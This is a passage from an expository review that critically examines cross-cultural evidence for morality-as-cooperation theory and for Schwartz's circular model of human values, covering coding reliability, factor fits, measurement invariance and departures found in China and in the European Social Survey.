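The average society had records of 4.4 of the seven behaviours. The Hokkien of Taiwan had records of all seven, while the Somali and the Khasi had one each. The regions did not differ significantly in how often the behaviours appeared, but with about ten societies per region, the comparison could have detected only large differences.

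### Doubts about the coding

Curry and Mullins coded all the paragraphs themselves, knowing what they hoped to find. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had marked as relevant. Any disapproval that Curry and Mullins had overlooked would be in the other 2,034 paragraphs, which nobody unaware of the hypothesis read.

The third coder agreed moderately with the first two, with an overall Cohen's kappa of .58 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was .75 for property but only .14 for fairness, because the third coder had counted any praise of sharing as fairness. The three then discussed their differences until they agreed.

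Curry and colleagues reply that the coders sometimes disagreed about whether a paragraph contained approval, but never about whether the paragraph was positive or negative. Recoding would therefore change the counts without producing many cases of disapproval. This is a good answer for the paragraphs that all three coders read.

It does not deal with how the team defined the categories, however. The family category includes giving relatives preferential treatment, and the fairness category includes dividing things without favouritism. If a passage condemned a chief for giving his brothers the best land, coders could therefore have counted it as approval of fairness rather than disapproval of favouring family. The team found 18 other passages in which two of the values conflicted, half of them involving family and group, but counted none as disapproval because the passages did not present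 either side as bad.

Broad categories can also hide disagreement about particular acts:

- Reciprocity includes taking revenge. Yet in an earlier survey that Curry and his co-authors cite, people considered vengeance by kin groups legitimate in only 90 of 168 societies.
- Fairness includes both equal division and division by contribution, the two ideas that MFQ-2 separates.
- Nearly every society respected property, but societies varied considerably in who could own what, including whether people could own each other.

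Gaps in the records are another difficulty. The team found nothing on 156 (37%) of the 420 combinations of sixty societies and seven behaviours. They point out that the ethnographers were not collecting evidence for this theory, and that societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to have more of the seven values (*r* = .43). That correlation accounts for only about 18% of the variation between societies, so thin coverage is part of the explanation but perhaps not most of it. Strict coding explains much of the gap for fairness. Praise for sharing was common, but the coders counted only cases where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute.

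A missing record could also mean that people were indifferent. The team say they would have noticed any explicit indifference and saw none. But an ethnographer is much more likely to write down a rule than to remark that people have no view on something, so the records would rarely show indifference.

### A machine reading of 256 societies

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to the rest of the archive. They compiled lists of English words and phrases for each value, such as "gallant" for heroism (bravery or generosity) and "split the difference" for fairness. They then used software to count these terms in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics from 256 societies. They also fitted a statistical model to the earlier hand codes to predict from the word counts whether a human coder would have found each value.

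| Value | Hand coding, 60 societies | Software, same 60 | Software, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (heroism for the software) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The software flagged most values far too often. In the original 60 societies, it flagged 579 paragraphs for family values, but the human coders had marked only 110 of them. It agreed with the coders on about 80% of paragraphs, but a program that never flagged anything would have agreed on 94%, because only 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs had a family code. The kappas ranged from .08 for fairness to .25 for family.

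Alfano and colleagues argue that the software probably overestimates by about the same amount everywhere, so the true frequencies should be similar in the 196 added societies. This is a reasonable guess, but checking it would require hand coding those societies too.

Counting words also can't distinguish approval from disapproval, as Alfano and colleagues acknowledge. "Helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. The larger study therefore shows that ethnographers wrote about these topics in many more places, but it doesn't add to the evidence that people approve of the behavior. It also does little to address the worry about coders who know the hypothesis, because proponents of the theory wrote the word lists and fitted the model to the earlier codes.

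The passages that Alfano and colleagues read themselves are more informative. One ethnographer reported that the !Kung San of southern Africa do not value fighting or idealize aggressive masculinity. Another wrote that the Navajo have no conception of a moral obligation to repay help. Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal and admired daring theft by young men.

Alfano and colleagues think these cases reflect competition between the seven values rather than rejection of any of them. That explanation fits the thefts, since people admired the thief's courage. It fits the !Kung less well, because the ethnographer described an ideal as absent, not as outweighed by another. But the passage is only about fighting, and people can be brave in other ways. The Navajo case is an even weaker counterexample, since another ethnographer reported that the Navajo expect people to repay every debt.

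### Approval and structure

Two values can have the same average ratings in two societies but be correlated differently, as in the earlier example of tradition and conformity. Suppose an ethnographer visits two societies where everyone approves of helping family and helping the group. In one, the people who care most about family also care most about the group, while in the other the two concerns are unrelated. The ethnographer would probably report that people in both societies value family and group, but a factor analysis would find one concern in the first society and two in the second.

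Universal approval is therefore compatible with quite different value structures. The ethnographic studies recorded whether a society approved of each behaviour, but not how its members differed, so they could not detect structure. They also could not detect priorities. Curry and his co-authors had the impression that some societies put family above group and others put group above family, but they could not measure this.

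Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa (2019), in *Mapping morality with a compass*, separate a prediction about content from one about structure. They predict that people will see all seven kinds of cooperation as morally relevant, and that concern for each will vary independently because the kinds of cooperation people depend on also vary independently. Testing the structural prediction requires a questionnaire, which should yield seven factors.

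### The cooperation questionnaire

The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire (MAC-Q) has 42 items in the same two formats as MFQ-1, relevance and judgment. In one relevance item, respondents say how much it matters "whether or not someone did what they had agreed to do". One judgment item is "You should always put the interests of your family first". Curry and his co-authors started with 154 items and kept three per value in each format, partly based on how well each item correlated with others for the same value.

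In a British sample of 1,392 people, both halves of the questionnaire produced the seven expected factors. This is weak evidence, since the team chose the items using the same answers. A sample of 469 Americans provided a better test. The relevance items again produced seven factors, but an analysis of the judgment items suggested five. Group largely merged with reciprocity, and bravery with deference. The seven-factor model of the judgment items also had an inadequate CFI in both countries, even by the team's cutoff of .90 rather than the usual .95.

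The two formats did not agree well either. For most values, people who scored high on the relevance items also tended to score high on the judgment items, but not for fairness and property. If both formats measured the same concern with property, the scores should rise and fall together.

Studies in other countries mostly repeat this pattern:

- *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* (2021), which tested the Turkish version, found good fit for the relevance items.
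- In *Cross-Cultural Validation of the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire in Brazil*, with 223 respondents, the relevance items fitted well and were invariant with the original American sample. The judgment items did less well.
- In *Morality-as-Cooperation Theory in Iran*, the relevance items fitted slightly better, but the judgment items were better at predicting other measures.

Most of the support for seven factors therefore comes from relevance items, the format that also gave MFQ-1 its highest CFIs. Even so, the seven factors are more distinct than MFQ-1's five, but these studies compare at most two countries at a time, so they are far from showing that the structure is universal.

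The Turkish researchers who tested MFQ-2 on 1,099 people also gave them the relevance half of MAC-Q. The seven cooperation factors fitted about as well as the six foundations, with a CFI of .997 when items could load on several factors. The researchers then compared how well each questionnaire predicted behaviour in two games played for money, though they paid out winnings to only a few randomly chosen players. In the public goods game, players choose how much to put into a common pool, which the researchers double and share out equally. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another.

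The total MAC-Q score correlated at .22 with contributions to the pool and at .15 with giving. The total MFQ-2 score correlated at .06 with contributions, and care was the only foundation clearly related to giving, at .07. MAC-Q was the better predictor of behaviour, but a correlation of .22 explains only about 5% of the variation. Across eight outcomes that also included religiosity, political ideology and reasoning, MFQ-2 explained more of the variation on average, 12% compared with 5% for MAC-Q.

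The comparison does not settle which theory has the right structure. MFQ-2 asks people how well statements describe them, while the MAC-Q items asked about relevance, so the difference may come partly from the question format. No single MAC-Q scale did noticeably better than the total score, which a general concern with cooperation could explain without seven separate values.

### What approval can decide between theories

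Moral foundations theorists also expect people to approve of loyalty, respect for authority and fairness, so finding this approval in 60 societies does not favour one theory over the other. In a comment published with the 60-society study, the psychologist Paul Bloom argued that the cooperation account also needs evidence that people do not moralise behaviour unrelated to cooperation. He thought people plainly do moralise such behaviour, and gave sex and the treatment of the dead as examples. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added the Indian prohibition on killing cows.

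Curry and colleagues reply that much of this may turn out to concern cooperation. Rules against infidelity could protect an exchange between partners, and rules against incest could protect kin. People may protect cows because they regard them as family, as a mark of group identity, as a sign of wealth and status, or as deserving gratitude for what they provide. These explanations are possible, but having four of them for one taboo shows how easily almost any rule can count as cooperative, which makes the theory harder to refute.

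Bloom also asked whether utilitarians who deny special duties to family, or anarchists who reject deference, would count against the cooperation account. Curry and his co-authors replied that they had looked for such views in the 60 societies and found none, so these people are probably outliers. Their reply is fair as a claim about what most societies approve of, but an archive that describes whole societies is poorly suited to finding dissenters.

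Purity is a sharper test of the cooperation account. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a review, objects that the account neglects the role of disgust in moral reactions. Curry's own British respondents rated purity considerations as morally relevant, and he and his co-authors acknowledged that this appeared to contradict their prediction. They had also predicted that care and purity would not form separate factors. That held for the MFQ-1 relevance items in Britain, but purity did form its own factor among the judgment items, and care and purity factors have since appeared in MFQ-2 data from several countries. MFQ-2's designers wrote items for exactly those factors, so a fairer test would give the same people in many countries items for both theories in a single format.

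## The Schwartz circle and its main cross-national tests

Schwartz's theory places basic values on a circle, and the positions of two values predict how strongly people's ratings of them should correlate, compared with other pairs. Ethnographic records can't show this kind of relation. They can show that a society approves of both bravery and family loyalty, but not whether the people who care most about one also care most about the other.

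### The circle as a formula

In the simplest mathematical version, the correlation between two values depends only on the angle *θ* between them, measured from the centre of the circle:

*r* = *a* + *b* cos *θ*

The constant *a* is the correlation between values at right angles, where the cosine is 0. The constant *b*, which must be positive, sets how much the correlation depends on position on the circle. Suppose that *a* is .2, *b* is .4 and ten values are spaced evenly, 36° apart.

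| Pair of values | Angle | Cosine | Correlation, raw ratings | Correlation, centred ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 36° | .81 | .52 | .37 |
| At right angles | 90° | 0 | .20 | −.05 |
| Opposites | 180° | −1 | −.20 | −.58 |

Centring, which removes any habit of rating everything highly, lowers all three correlations but leaves them in the same order.

Values can form a circle even if opposite values don't correlate negatively in the raw ratings. If *a* were .5, for example, opposites would correlate at +.1. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, explain that the defining pattern is for correlations to fall as the angle between values grows to 180° and rise again beyond that. They also distinguish a strict version, with equal spacing, from a looser one that allows unequal spacing, and Schwartz claims only the looser version.

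The looser version still predicts more than four separate groups of values would. In a circle, some values in a group lie closer to the next group than others do. For example, universalism and benevolence both belong to self-transcendence, but in Schwartz's original order universalism should correlate more strongly than benevolence with self-direction and less strongly with conformity.

Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, names a shared motive for each pair of neighbouring values on the circle. Tradition sits outside conformity in the same wedge, so benevolence and security each border both.

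| Neighbouring values | What they share |
|---|---|
| Power and achievement | Social superiority and esteem |
| Achievement and hedonism | Self-centred satisfaction |
| Hedonism and stimulation | Desire for pleasant arousal |
| Stimulation and self-direction | Interest in novelty and mastery |
| Self-direction and universalism | Reliance on one's own judgment, ease with diversity |
| Universalism and benevolence | Concern for others above selfish interests |
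| Benevolence and conformity | Behaviour that keeps close relationships going |
| Benevolence and tradition | Devotion to one's own group |
| Conformity and tradition | Putting social expectations before oneself |
| Tradition and security | Keeping arrangements that make life certain |
| Conformity and security | Protecting order and harmony |
| Security and power | Controlling people and resources to avoid uncertainty |

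These reasons are plausible, but a theorist could probably find a shared motive for other pairs of values too. Achievement and self-direction, for example, both involve competence. The order therefore needs support from data.

Most of that support comes from multidimensional scaling (MDS), which places strongly correlated values close together on a map. Steinmetz and colleagues point out that MDS is biased towards showing circles, so a ring on such a map is weak evidence. Even if all ten values correlated equally, MDS would spread them out in rings on a flat map.

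The order of the values around the ring is much better evidence. Ignoring rotations and mirror images, ten values can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 orders, so chance would almost never produce the predicted one. The four higher-order values have only three possible orders, so finding self-transcendence opposite self-enhancement is weak evidence in one country but good evidence in dozens.

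### Tests with abstract value words

Schwartz first tested the circle with the Schwartz Value Survey, which asks people to rate 56 values, such as "freedom" or "social order", as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from 7 (of supreme importance) down to 0 (not important), with −1 for anything opposed to the respondent's values. Fifty-two of the items represent the ten broader values in the theory. Schwartz included the other four to detect a possible eleventh, spirituality, which he was unsure he could derive from the universal requirements of human life.

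In *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), Schwartz reported results from 20 countries. The values had reasonably equivalent meanings across most groups, and the data showed the two oppositions that run across the circle. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) reports that the data came from 40 samples, mostly of students and teachers. Ten values could be told apart in most samples, but spirituality did not emerge as a separate value, and Schwartz left it out of the theory.

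By 1994 Schwartz had 97 samples from 44 countries, with 25,863 respondents. School teachers made up 41 of the samples and university students 42, so the range of people was narrow despite the number of countries. Schwartz acknowledged that the test covered only literate cultures.

Schwartz and Lilach Sagiv then examined where samples departed from the theory in *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values* (1995). Across 88 samples from 40 countries, about 16% of the single values in an average sample, or roughly nine of the 56, fell outside the region the theory predicted. They attributed about two thirds of these deviations to unreliable measurement and one third to real features of particular cultures.

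Sampling error alone will put some values in the wrong place on the circle. In a sample of 200, an observed correlation typically differs from the true one by around .06 or .07, so two correlations whose true values are .35 and .30 will often come out in the wrong order. Before researchers can say that a country has a different value structure, they have to show that its departures from the circle are larger than sampling error would produce.

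In *Structural equivalence of the values domain across cultures* (2008), Johnny Fontaine and colleagues, including Schwartz, tested Schwartz's theory on a student sample and a teacher sample from each of 38 countries. The theory described the average structure across samples very well. Sampling error explained some of the departures from it, but not all. The theory fitted students better than teachers, and Western countries better than non-Western ones.

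The remaining departures were related to countries' level of development. Schwartz's theory contrasts "growth" values (self-transcendence and openness to change), which people pursue when they are fairly free of anxiety, with "protection" values (conservation and self-enhancement), which help them guard against threats. Fontaine and colleagues found that people's answers separated the two more sharply in more developed countries. If the departures were only noise around one shared structure, they should not depend on development.

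An excellent average fit can also hide poor fit in individual samples, just as pooling countries can hide a factor model's failure in one of them. A later analysis by Ronald Fischer compared the value maps of 53 teacher samples with their overall map and found an average agreement of only .525, on a measure where 1 is perfect and anything below .85 usually counts as a mismatch. Teachers fit the circle less well than students, so this figure may understate the fit for respondents in general. It is still a reason to be careful with the early evidence, which supports the circle better as an average across samples than in each sample.

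### Portraits instead of words

In 2001 Schwartz and his collaborators published the Portrait Values Questionnaire, intended for adolescents and people with little schooling, who had found the abstract ratings hard. It never mentions values. Respondents judge how similar the person in each portrait is to them, using only that person's goals. They are not asked how similar they are to the person, because that might bring to mind other features of their self-image.

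The response scale also has four degrees of similarity and only two of dissimilarity, because most people think well of most values and finer distinctions are needed at the favourable end. Sheppard and colleagues reviewed instruments used across cultures and found that, among the measures of Schwartz's values, the portrait questionnaires had the best evidence of reliability, including evidence from samples in South Africa and China.

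Changing the question format is a good test of whether a structure reflects people's values or the design of the questionnaire. In moral foundations research, for example, the two formats of MFQ-1 partly determined how its items grouped. The Schwartz circle held up fairly well when the format changed. The portraits produced the same two oppositions as the abstract words, even though rating "social order" and judging one's similarity to a stranger are very different tasks.

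The finer order was less consistent. Universalism and benevolence changed places in at least part of the circle in 58% of 112 samples that answered the 40-item portrait questionnaire. This reversal had not appeared in studies that used the Schwartz Value Survey before 2000.

### From ten values to 19

Schwartz divided the circle into ten values and chose varied items for each, so that together they covered a whole stretch of the continuum. Varied items correlate weakly with one another, which lowers reliability, and items near a boundary also correlate with the neighbouring value. Narrower values should reduce both problems because their items can be more alike.

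In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues looked for ways to divide the theory's ten values. They identified which values had definitions containing more than one idea, then looked for matching subregions in value maps from 344 samples in 83 countries and checked earlier factor analyses. They ended up with 19 values.

| Original value | Values in the 2012 version |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thought; action |
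| Stimulation | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Achievement |
| Power | Dominance over people; control of resources |
| (Between power and security) | Face, meaning protection of one's public image |
| Security | Personal; societal |
| Tradition | Tradition |
| Conformity | Following rules; not upsetting other people |
| (Between conformity and benevolence) | Humility |
| Benevolence | Caring; dependability |
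| Universalism | Tolerance; concern for equality and justice; protecting nature |

Some items in the older questionnaires already measured face and humility but were counted under power and tradition. Treating the two as separate values filled gaps in the circle where earlier maps had few items.

Nineteen values need not contradict ten, because the formula can place narrower values on the same curve. Suppose self-direction occupies a 36° wedge and is split into two halves whose centres are 18° apart, with independent thought on the side nearer universalism. With the same constants as before, the two halves correlate at .58, more than any neighbours in the ten-value circle. The thought half is 27° from universalism and correlates with it at .56, while the action half is 45° away and correlates at .48. The average of these two correlations is .52, the same as the correlation between undivided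 self-direction and universalism.

Splitting a value into narrower ones would contradict the theory if one of them landed away from the original value's place on the circle. For instance, if personal security appeared next to stimulation, the original security value would have combined things that don't belong together. The theory also requires that the 19 values can be merged back into ten, and then into four, without rearranging the circle.

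There is evidence that some of the narrower values are distinct. In an Italian sample, older people cared more about protecting nature than younger people did (*r* = .26) but less about tolerance (*r* = −.13). A single universalism score would not show this difference. Similarly, in Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for societal security strongly predicted seeing immigration as harmful, but concern for personal security did not.

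Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19 values on 15 samples from 10 countries, with 6,059 respondents, about two thirds of them students. The countries were Israel, New Zealand, Turkey, the United States and six in Europe. Respondents answered 57 new portrait items, three per value, on a 6-point scale in nine samples and an 11-point scale in the other six.

In a confirmatory factor analysis (CFA), each item loaded on one of 19 factors, and all items loaded equally on a general factor that absorbed any tendency to give high ratings. MFQ-2 has no comparable safeguard. The first model had a CFI of .869 for the 6-point samples and .843 for the 11-point ones. Dropping nine items and moving one to another value raised these figures to .915 and .892. The changes were chosen and tested on the same answers, so the improvement is probably slightly overstated.

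No two of the 19 factors correlated above .80, whereas the five moral foundations produced impossible correlations. However, the 19 factors were tested in only ten countries, compared with 27 for the moral foundations.

The researchers used a fixed rule to decide whether a value had its own region on the map. A value with three items passed if the items could be connected while enclosing no more than one item from another value. On average, 17.8 of the 19 values passed in each sample. The software started its search from the predicted circle, which could have favoured that arrangement, but starting from positions calculated from the data gave very similar results. The 19 values could be merged back into ten in 13 of the 15 samples and into the four higher-order values in all 15.

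The predicted order held for much of the circle but failed in one important place. Schwartz and colleagues had put universalism next to self-direction and benevolence next to the conservation values, as in the original theory. In all 15 samples, the two were reversed. (In three of the samples, tolerance stayed next to self-direction.)

They could rule out earlier researchers' explanation that the shared word "should" might have drawn universalism and conformity items together, because only one of the nine new universalism items contained it. They suggested instead that protecting nature has become a public norm in many countries, so endorsing it now resembles following rules and avoiding threats. They also noted that the new benevolence items concern people one chooses to be close to, which makes these items more compatible with independence. They admitted that neither explanation was definitive.

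The reversal contradicts Schwartz's predicted order, which he had derived from what the values mean. The failure is limited, because universalism and benevolence remained next to each other, within the same higher-order value and opposite power and achievement.

### Forty-nine cultural groups

The largest test of the 19 values is *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022). It combined answers to the final questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, from 53,472 people in 32 languages between 2017 and 2020. Some countries supplied more than one group, such as French and English speakers in Canada.

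Local researchers recruited the samples, most of them convenience samples, for their own projects. Sample sizes ranged from 226 people in Romania to 6,867 in the United States. About half the groups were European, while only two, Ghana and South Africa, were from sub-Saharan Africa, and both answered in English. Because the samples were so mixed, agreement between groups is more impressive, but a difference between two groups could come from age, recruitment or education rather than culture.

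**Reliability.** The 19 values had an average reliability of .70. Fifteen of them exceeded .60 in at least 41 of the 49 groups. The other four were weaker:

- Independent thought passed in 35 groups.
- Achievement passed in 27.
- Personal security passed in 16.
- Humility passed in only 4.

A threshold of .60 is lower than the usual .70 but reasonable for three-item scales. Reliability exceeded .70 for all four higher-order values in every group. When Schwartz and Cieciuch merged the narrow values back into the original ten, the average reliability was .76, compared with .64 for the 40-item portrait questionnaire and .61 for the Schwartz Value Survey.

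**Fit of the factor models.** Schwartz and Cieciuch ran a separate CFA for each higher-order value instead of testing all 19 factors together. Items from opposite sides of the circle tend to load negatively on each other's factors, which would lower the fit of a single model whether or not neighbouring values are distinct. They accepted a CFI above .90, an RMSEA below .08 and an SRMR below .06. The CFI and RMSEA cutoffs are looser than usual, and the SRMR cutoff is stricter.

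| Higher-order value | Narrow values included | Groups passing on CFI | Groups passing on RMSEA | Groups passing on SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 6 | 48 | 49 | 49 |
| Openness to change | 4 | 44 | 43 | 44 |
| Conservation | 6 | 42 | 47 | 41 |
| Self-enhancement | 3 | 38 | 22 | 36 |

The self-enhancement model failed on RMSEA in more than half the groups, partly because some items were nearly synonyms, such as having ambitions and being successful. Schwartz and Cieciuch adjusted the model separately for each problem group until all 49 groups passed. The first results are more trustworthy, because a model that researchers may adjust in each country is bound to fit.

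People in more developed countries also distinguished achievement from the two kinds of power more clearly. The fit of the self-enhancement model correlated at .55 with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that scarce resources lead people to focus more on pursuing their own interests and less on fine distinctions between ways of doing so.

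These separate models are a less demanding test than the one MFQ-2 faced, in which all six foundations had to fit at once. They also can't show whether values on either side of a boundary are distinct, such as humility (grouped here with self-transcendence) and not upsetting others (a conservation value). Those two were the only pair whose regions merged on the combined map of the 2012 samples that used the 6-point scale.

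**Measurement invariance.** Schwartz and Cieciuch then fitted each model to all 49 groups together. The table gives the CFI at each level of invariance.

| Higher-order value | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | .953 | .947 | .877 |
| Openness to change | .941 | .930 | .823 |
| Conservation | .940 | .933 | .865 |
| Self-enhancement | .941 | .923 | .803 |

They concluded that the first three models, which cover 16 of the 19 values, reached metric invariance. The openness model was borderline because its CFI fell by .011, just over their limit of .01. The three self-enhancement values did not reach metric invariance, and their model's RMSEA was too high even at the configural step. None of the 19 values reached scalar invariance.

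For a claim about structure, the equal loadings of 16 values matter more than the lack of scalar invariance, which mainly stops researchers from comparing averages, such as how much Ghanaians and Swedes value tradition. Schwartz and Cieciuch did not test whether smaller sets of countries would reach scalar invariance.

Schwartz and Cieciuch averaged the correlations from all 49 groups, weighting each group equally, and mapped the result. The 19 values appeared around the circle in exactly the theorised order.

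However, that order differed from the one Schwartz and colleagues had predicted in 2012. The revised theory puts benevolence next to self-direction and protecting nature next to humility, as the 2012 samples had suggested. The 2022 result is a fair test of the revised order because it comes from new respondents, but it doesn't support the original reasoning for placing universalism next to self-direction.

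Schwartz and Cieciuch then compared each group's map with the combined map. They aligned the maps by Procrustes rotation and calculated Tucker's phi for each of the two dimensions. Phi is 1 when two sets of coordinates are proportional, and they counted any value above .90 as a match.

All 49 groups matched on the first dimension, which separates values focused on oneself from values focused on other people, and the average phi was .964. On the second, which mostly separates growth from protection, 40 groups matched and the average was .930. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below .85, a clear mismatch. Phi on the second dimension was again higher in more developed countries, correlating at .48 with the Human Development Index. Sample size had no effect, so chance is a poor explanation for the weaker matches.

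Phi is good at detecting a broadly different layout but poor at detecting a wrong order. On an evenly spaced circle of 19 values, swapping two neighbours lowers it by at most about .01. If the five universalism and benevolence values were moved from the order Schwartz and colleagues predicted in 2012 to the order they observed, the average phi would still be about .91, which is a pass. The scores therefore show that nearly every group arranges its values in roughly the same way, but not that each group reproduces the full order of 19, which only the combined map does.

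Priorities were also fairly similar across groups, though the lack of scalar invariance makes the averages hard to compare. After centring, the typical group ranked the two benevolence values highest, then the two kinds of self-direction, and ranked tradition and the two kinds of power lowest. Schwartz and Bardi had found a similar ranking two decades earlier using abstract value words.

### A larger test in China

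The Chinese sample in the 49-group study had only 1,201 people. In 2023 and 2024, Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave a new Chinese translation of the PVQ-RR to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 (*The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, 2025). Just over half were aged 11 to 17 and filled in the questionnaire at school.

Earlier Chinese results had been inconsistent. Wang and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which five of six Chinese samples fitted the circle poorly, followed by a study of 10,652 undergraduates in which the ten-value version fitted. Another study, of 2,569 people, found that achievement correlated with values far from it on the circle and only weakly with its neighbours.

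The four factor models fitted about as well in the new sample as in the 49 groups, with CFIs from .908 for conservation to .958 for openness. Loadings and intercepts were equal for men and women. Loadings were roughly equal across age groups but intercepts were not, so a teenager and a 45-year-old who care equally about a value may give different answers.

The map reproduced both oppositions, with self-transcendence opposite self-enhancement and openness opposite conservation. But three of the 19 values were out of place. Dependability, the part of benevolence about being reliable and trustworthy, was between self-enhancement and conservation, on the other side of the map from caring. Personal and societal security were both closer to universalism than expected.

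Wang and colleagues attribute the position of dependability to Confucian ideas about trust. On their account, a person in China needs a reputation for integrity to succeed, and being reliable also means fulfilling the duties of one's role, so the value serves both ambition and social order. They explain the security values through collectivism, since people who see their own safety as part of the group's safety connect it with everyone's welfare.

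The Confucian explanation may be right, but the dependability items were also rather unreliable, at .55, and translation or the respondents' age could matter too. The earlier Chinese sample, which was older on average and used a different translation, had a phi above .90 on both dimensions. On a circle of 19 evenly spaced values, moving a single value to the opposite side would lower the average phi to about .89, so dependability could still have been out of place in that sample, but probably not by as much.

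Wang and colleagues also compared subgroups with the map for the whole Chinese sample, and phi was above .98 for both men and women. This shows that Chinese men and women share a layout, but not that the layout matches Schwartz's theory or the 49-group map. The 51–60 age group matched much less closely, at .78 and .48, but it had only 91 people.

The Chinese sample also differed from the usual ranking of values. Societal security came first, ahead of caring, but the two kinds of power came last, as they do almost everywhere.

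### Departures that recur

The combined map from 49 groups makes the Chinese security result look less specific to China. Societal security lay closer to the centre of that map than the other values, because it correlated more positively with universalism than its place on the circle implied. Schwartz and Cieciuch think the two share a concern with the wellbeing of society as a whole. China may therefore show a stronger version of a tendency that exists elsewhere. If so, the Chinese result is a reason to revise the position of security on the circle generally.

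Tradition tends to sit further from the centre than its neighbours, as it did in 12 of the 15 samples in 2012 and, slightly, on the combined map in 2022. Schwartz and colleagues think this is because tradition is abstract and strongly opposed to openness. The circular model doesn't predict distance from the centre, so this is only weak evidence against it.

The case for humility as a separate value is much weaker than the case for tradition or caring. In 2012, humility and the value of not upsetting others swapped places on the circle from one sample to the next. Humility's reliability was only .47 in the Chinese study, and the same on average across the 49 groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that humility combines concern for others with obedience to social expectations, so no set of similar items could capture it. If so, its position between the two depends partly on which items the questionnaire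 uses.

The weaker contrast between growth and protection in less developed countries is the most important departure, because it appeared with both kinds of questionnaire and concerns one of the circle's main dimensions. Schwartz and Cieciuch think development gives people more freedom to choose personal growth goals, which then separate more clearly from the need for safety. If so, living conditions partly shape the circle.

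Part of the pattern could instead come from how people answer questionnaires. Respondents in poorer countries may have less practice with surveys or have to answer in a second language, and careless or uniform answers blur any contrast. Ghana was one of the three clear mismatches, and its 400 respondents, young adults with an average age of 23, answered in English. The Ghanaian trainee teachers whose MFQ-2 answers barely separated five of the six moral foundations also responded in English. Questionnaires in Ghanaian languages would help show whether people there organise their values differently or the surveys measured them badly.

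## Where the Schwartz circle weakens

Much of the evidence for the Schwartz circle comes from students, teachers and other people who were easy to recruit. The European Social Survey has better samples because it interviews a random sample of residents aged 15 and over in each participating country every two years. Since 2002 it has included the PVQ-21, which has two portraits for each of the ten original values and a third for universalism.

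### Seven values instead of ten

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, analysed the first round, with 39,596 respondents in 20 countries. In each country, every item loaded at .4 or more on its intended value, but at least two pairs of values correlated so closely that the confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) could not separate them. Merging these pairs left five to eight values, depending on the country. Fifty-nine of the 61 merged pairs were neighbours on the circle.

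A single model worked for all 20 countries once the researchers merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, leaving seven values. They also had to let four items load on a second value from an opposing part of the circle. They then tested what the countries had in common.

| What the model holds equal across 20 countries | CFI |
|---|---|
| Grouping of items into seven values | .91 |
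| Loadings | .91 |
| Loadings and intercepts | .82 |
| Relations among the seven values | .88 |

Requiring equal loadings barely worsens the model's fit, but requiring equal intercepts worsens it greatly, so average scores can't be validly compared across all 20 countries. Comparisons of fewer countries are possible. After freeing five intercepts, for example, Davidov and his co-authors could compare Denmark with Spain, where security matters far more.

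The last row bears most directly on structure. The items measured the seven values in much the same way across countries, but how strongly the values were related to each other varied. This doesn't refute the circle, which specifies only the order of the values, but it means that the countries share a looser structure than a single set of relations.

Schwartz's theory treats values as a continuum, so it does the theory little harm when neighbouring values merge. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) of the same answers still gave each of the ten values its own region in 15 of the 20 countries. Davidov and colleagues suggest that confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) is more sensitive to having only two items per value because it picks up what items share, while MDS picks up the differences between them.

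The seven-value model did less well in the second round. In *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements*, Davidov (2008) applied it to 25 countries, and it gave an impossible solution in 11 of them because even seven values were too many.

| Separable values | Countries |
|---|---|
| 8 | Belgium, Finland, France, Iceland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden, Switzerland |
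| 7 | Austria, Denmark, Estonia, Germany |
| 6 | Great Britain, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, Turkey, Ukraine |
| 5 | Czech Republic, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Spain |

Most of the countries at the top are rich, but Poland is there too and Ireland is at the bottom, so wealth can't fully explain the ranking. In the 14 countries where the model fit, loadings were again comparable but intercepts were not. The model no longer fit in eight countries where it had fit two years earlier. National value structures are unlikely to change that fast, so part of the instability probably comes from the short questionnaire.

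Longer questionnaires recover much of the lost detail. Cieciuch and Davidov (2012), in *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21*, gave both versions to Germans and Poles. With 40 items, every value except stimulation reached scalar invariance. This is partly because partial invariance requires at least two items per value that work the same way across groups. A value measured by three items can still meet that requirement if one item works differently, but a value measured by two cannot.

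The 57-item questionnaire did better still, since all 19 narrow values passed the approximate (Bayesian) test in eight countries. The test assumed that differences between countries would typically be about .1, but Cieciuch and colleagues had to widen this tolerance to about .14 for stimulation, achievement and humility before the model fitted. They admit that nobody yet knows how much tolerance is too much. They also used convenience samples, with as few as 201 people in Switzerland.

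These results can't support the circle where it weakens, because the approximate test was run on one value at a time and left out the relations among values.

### Eight clusters of correlations

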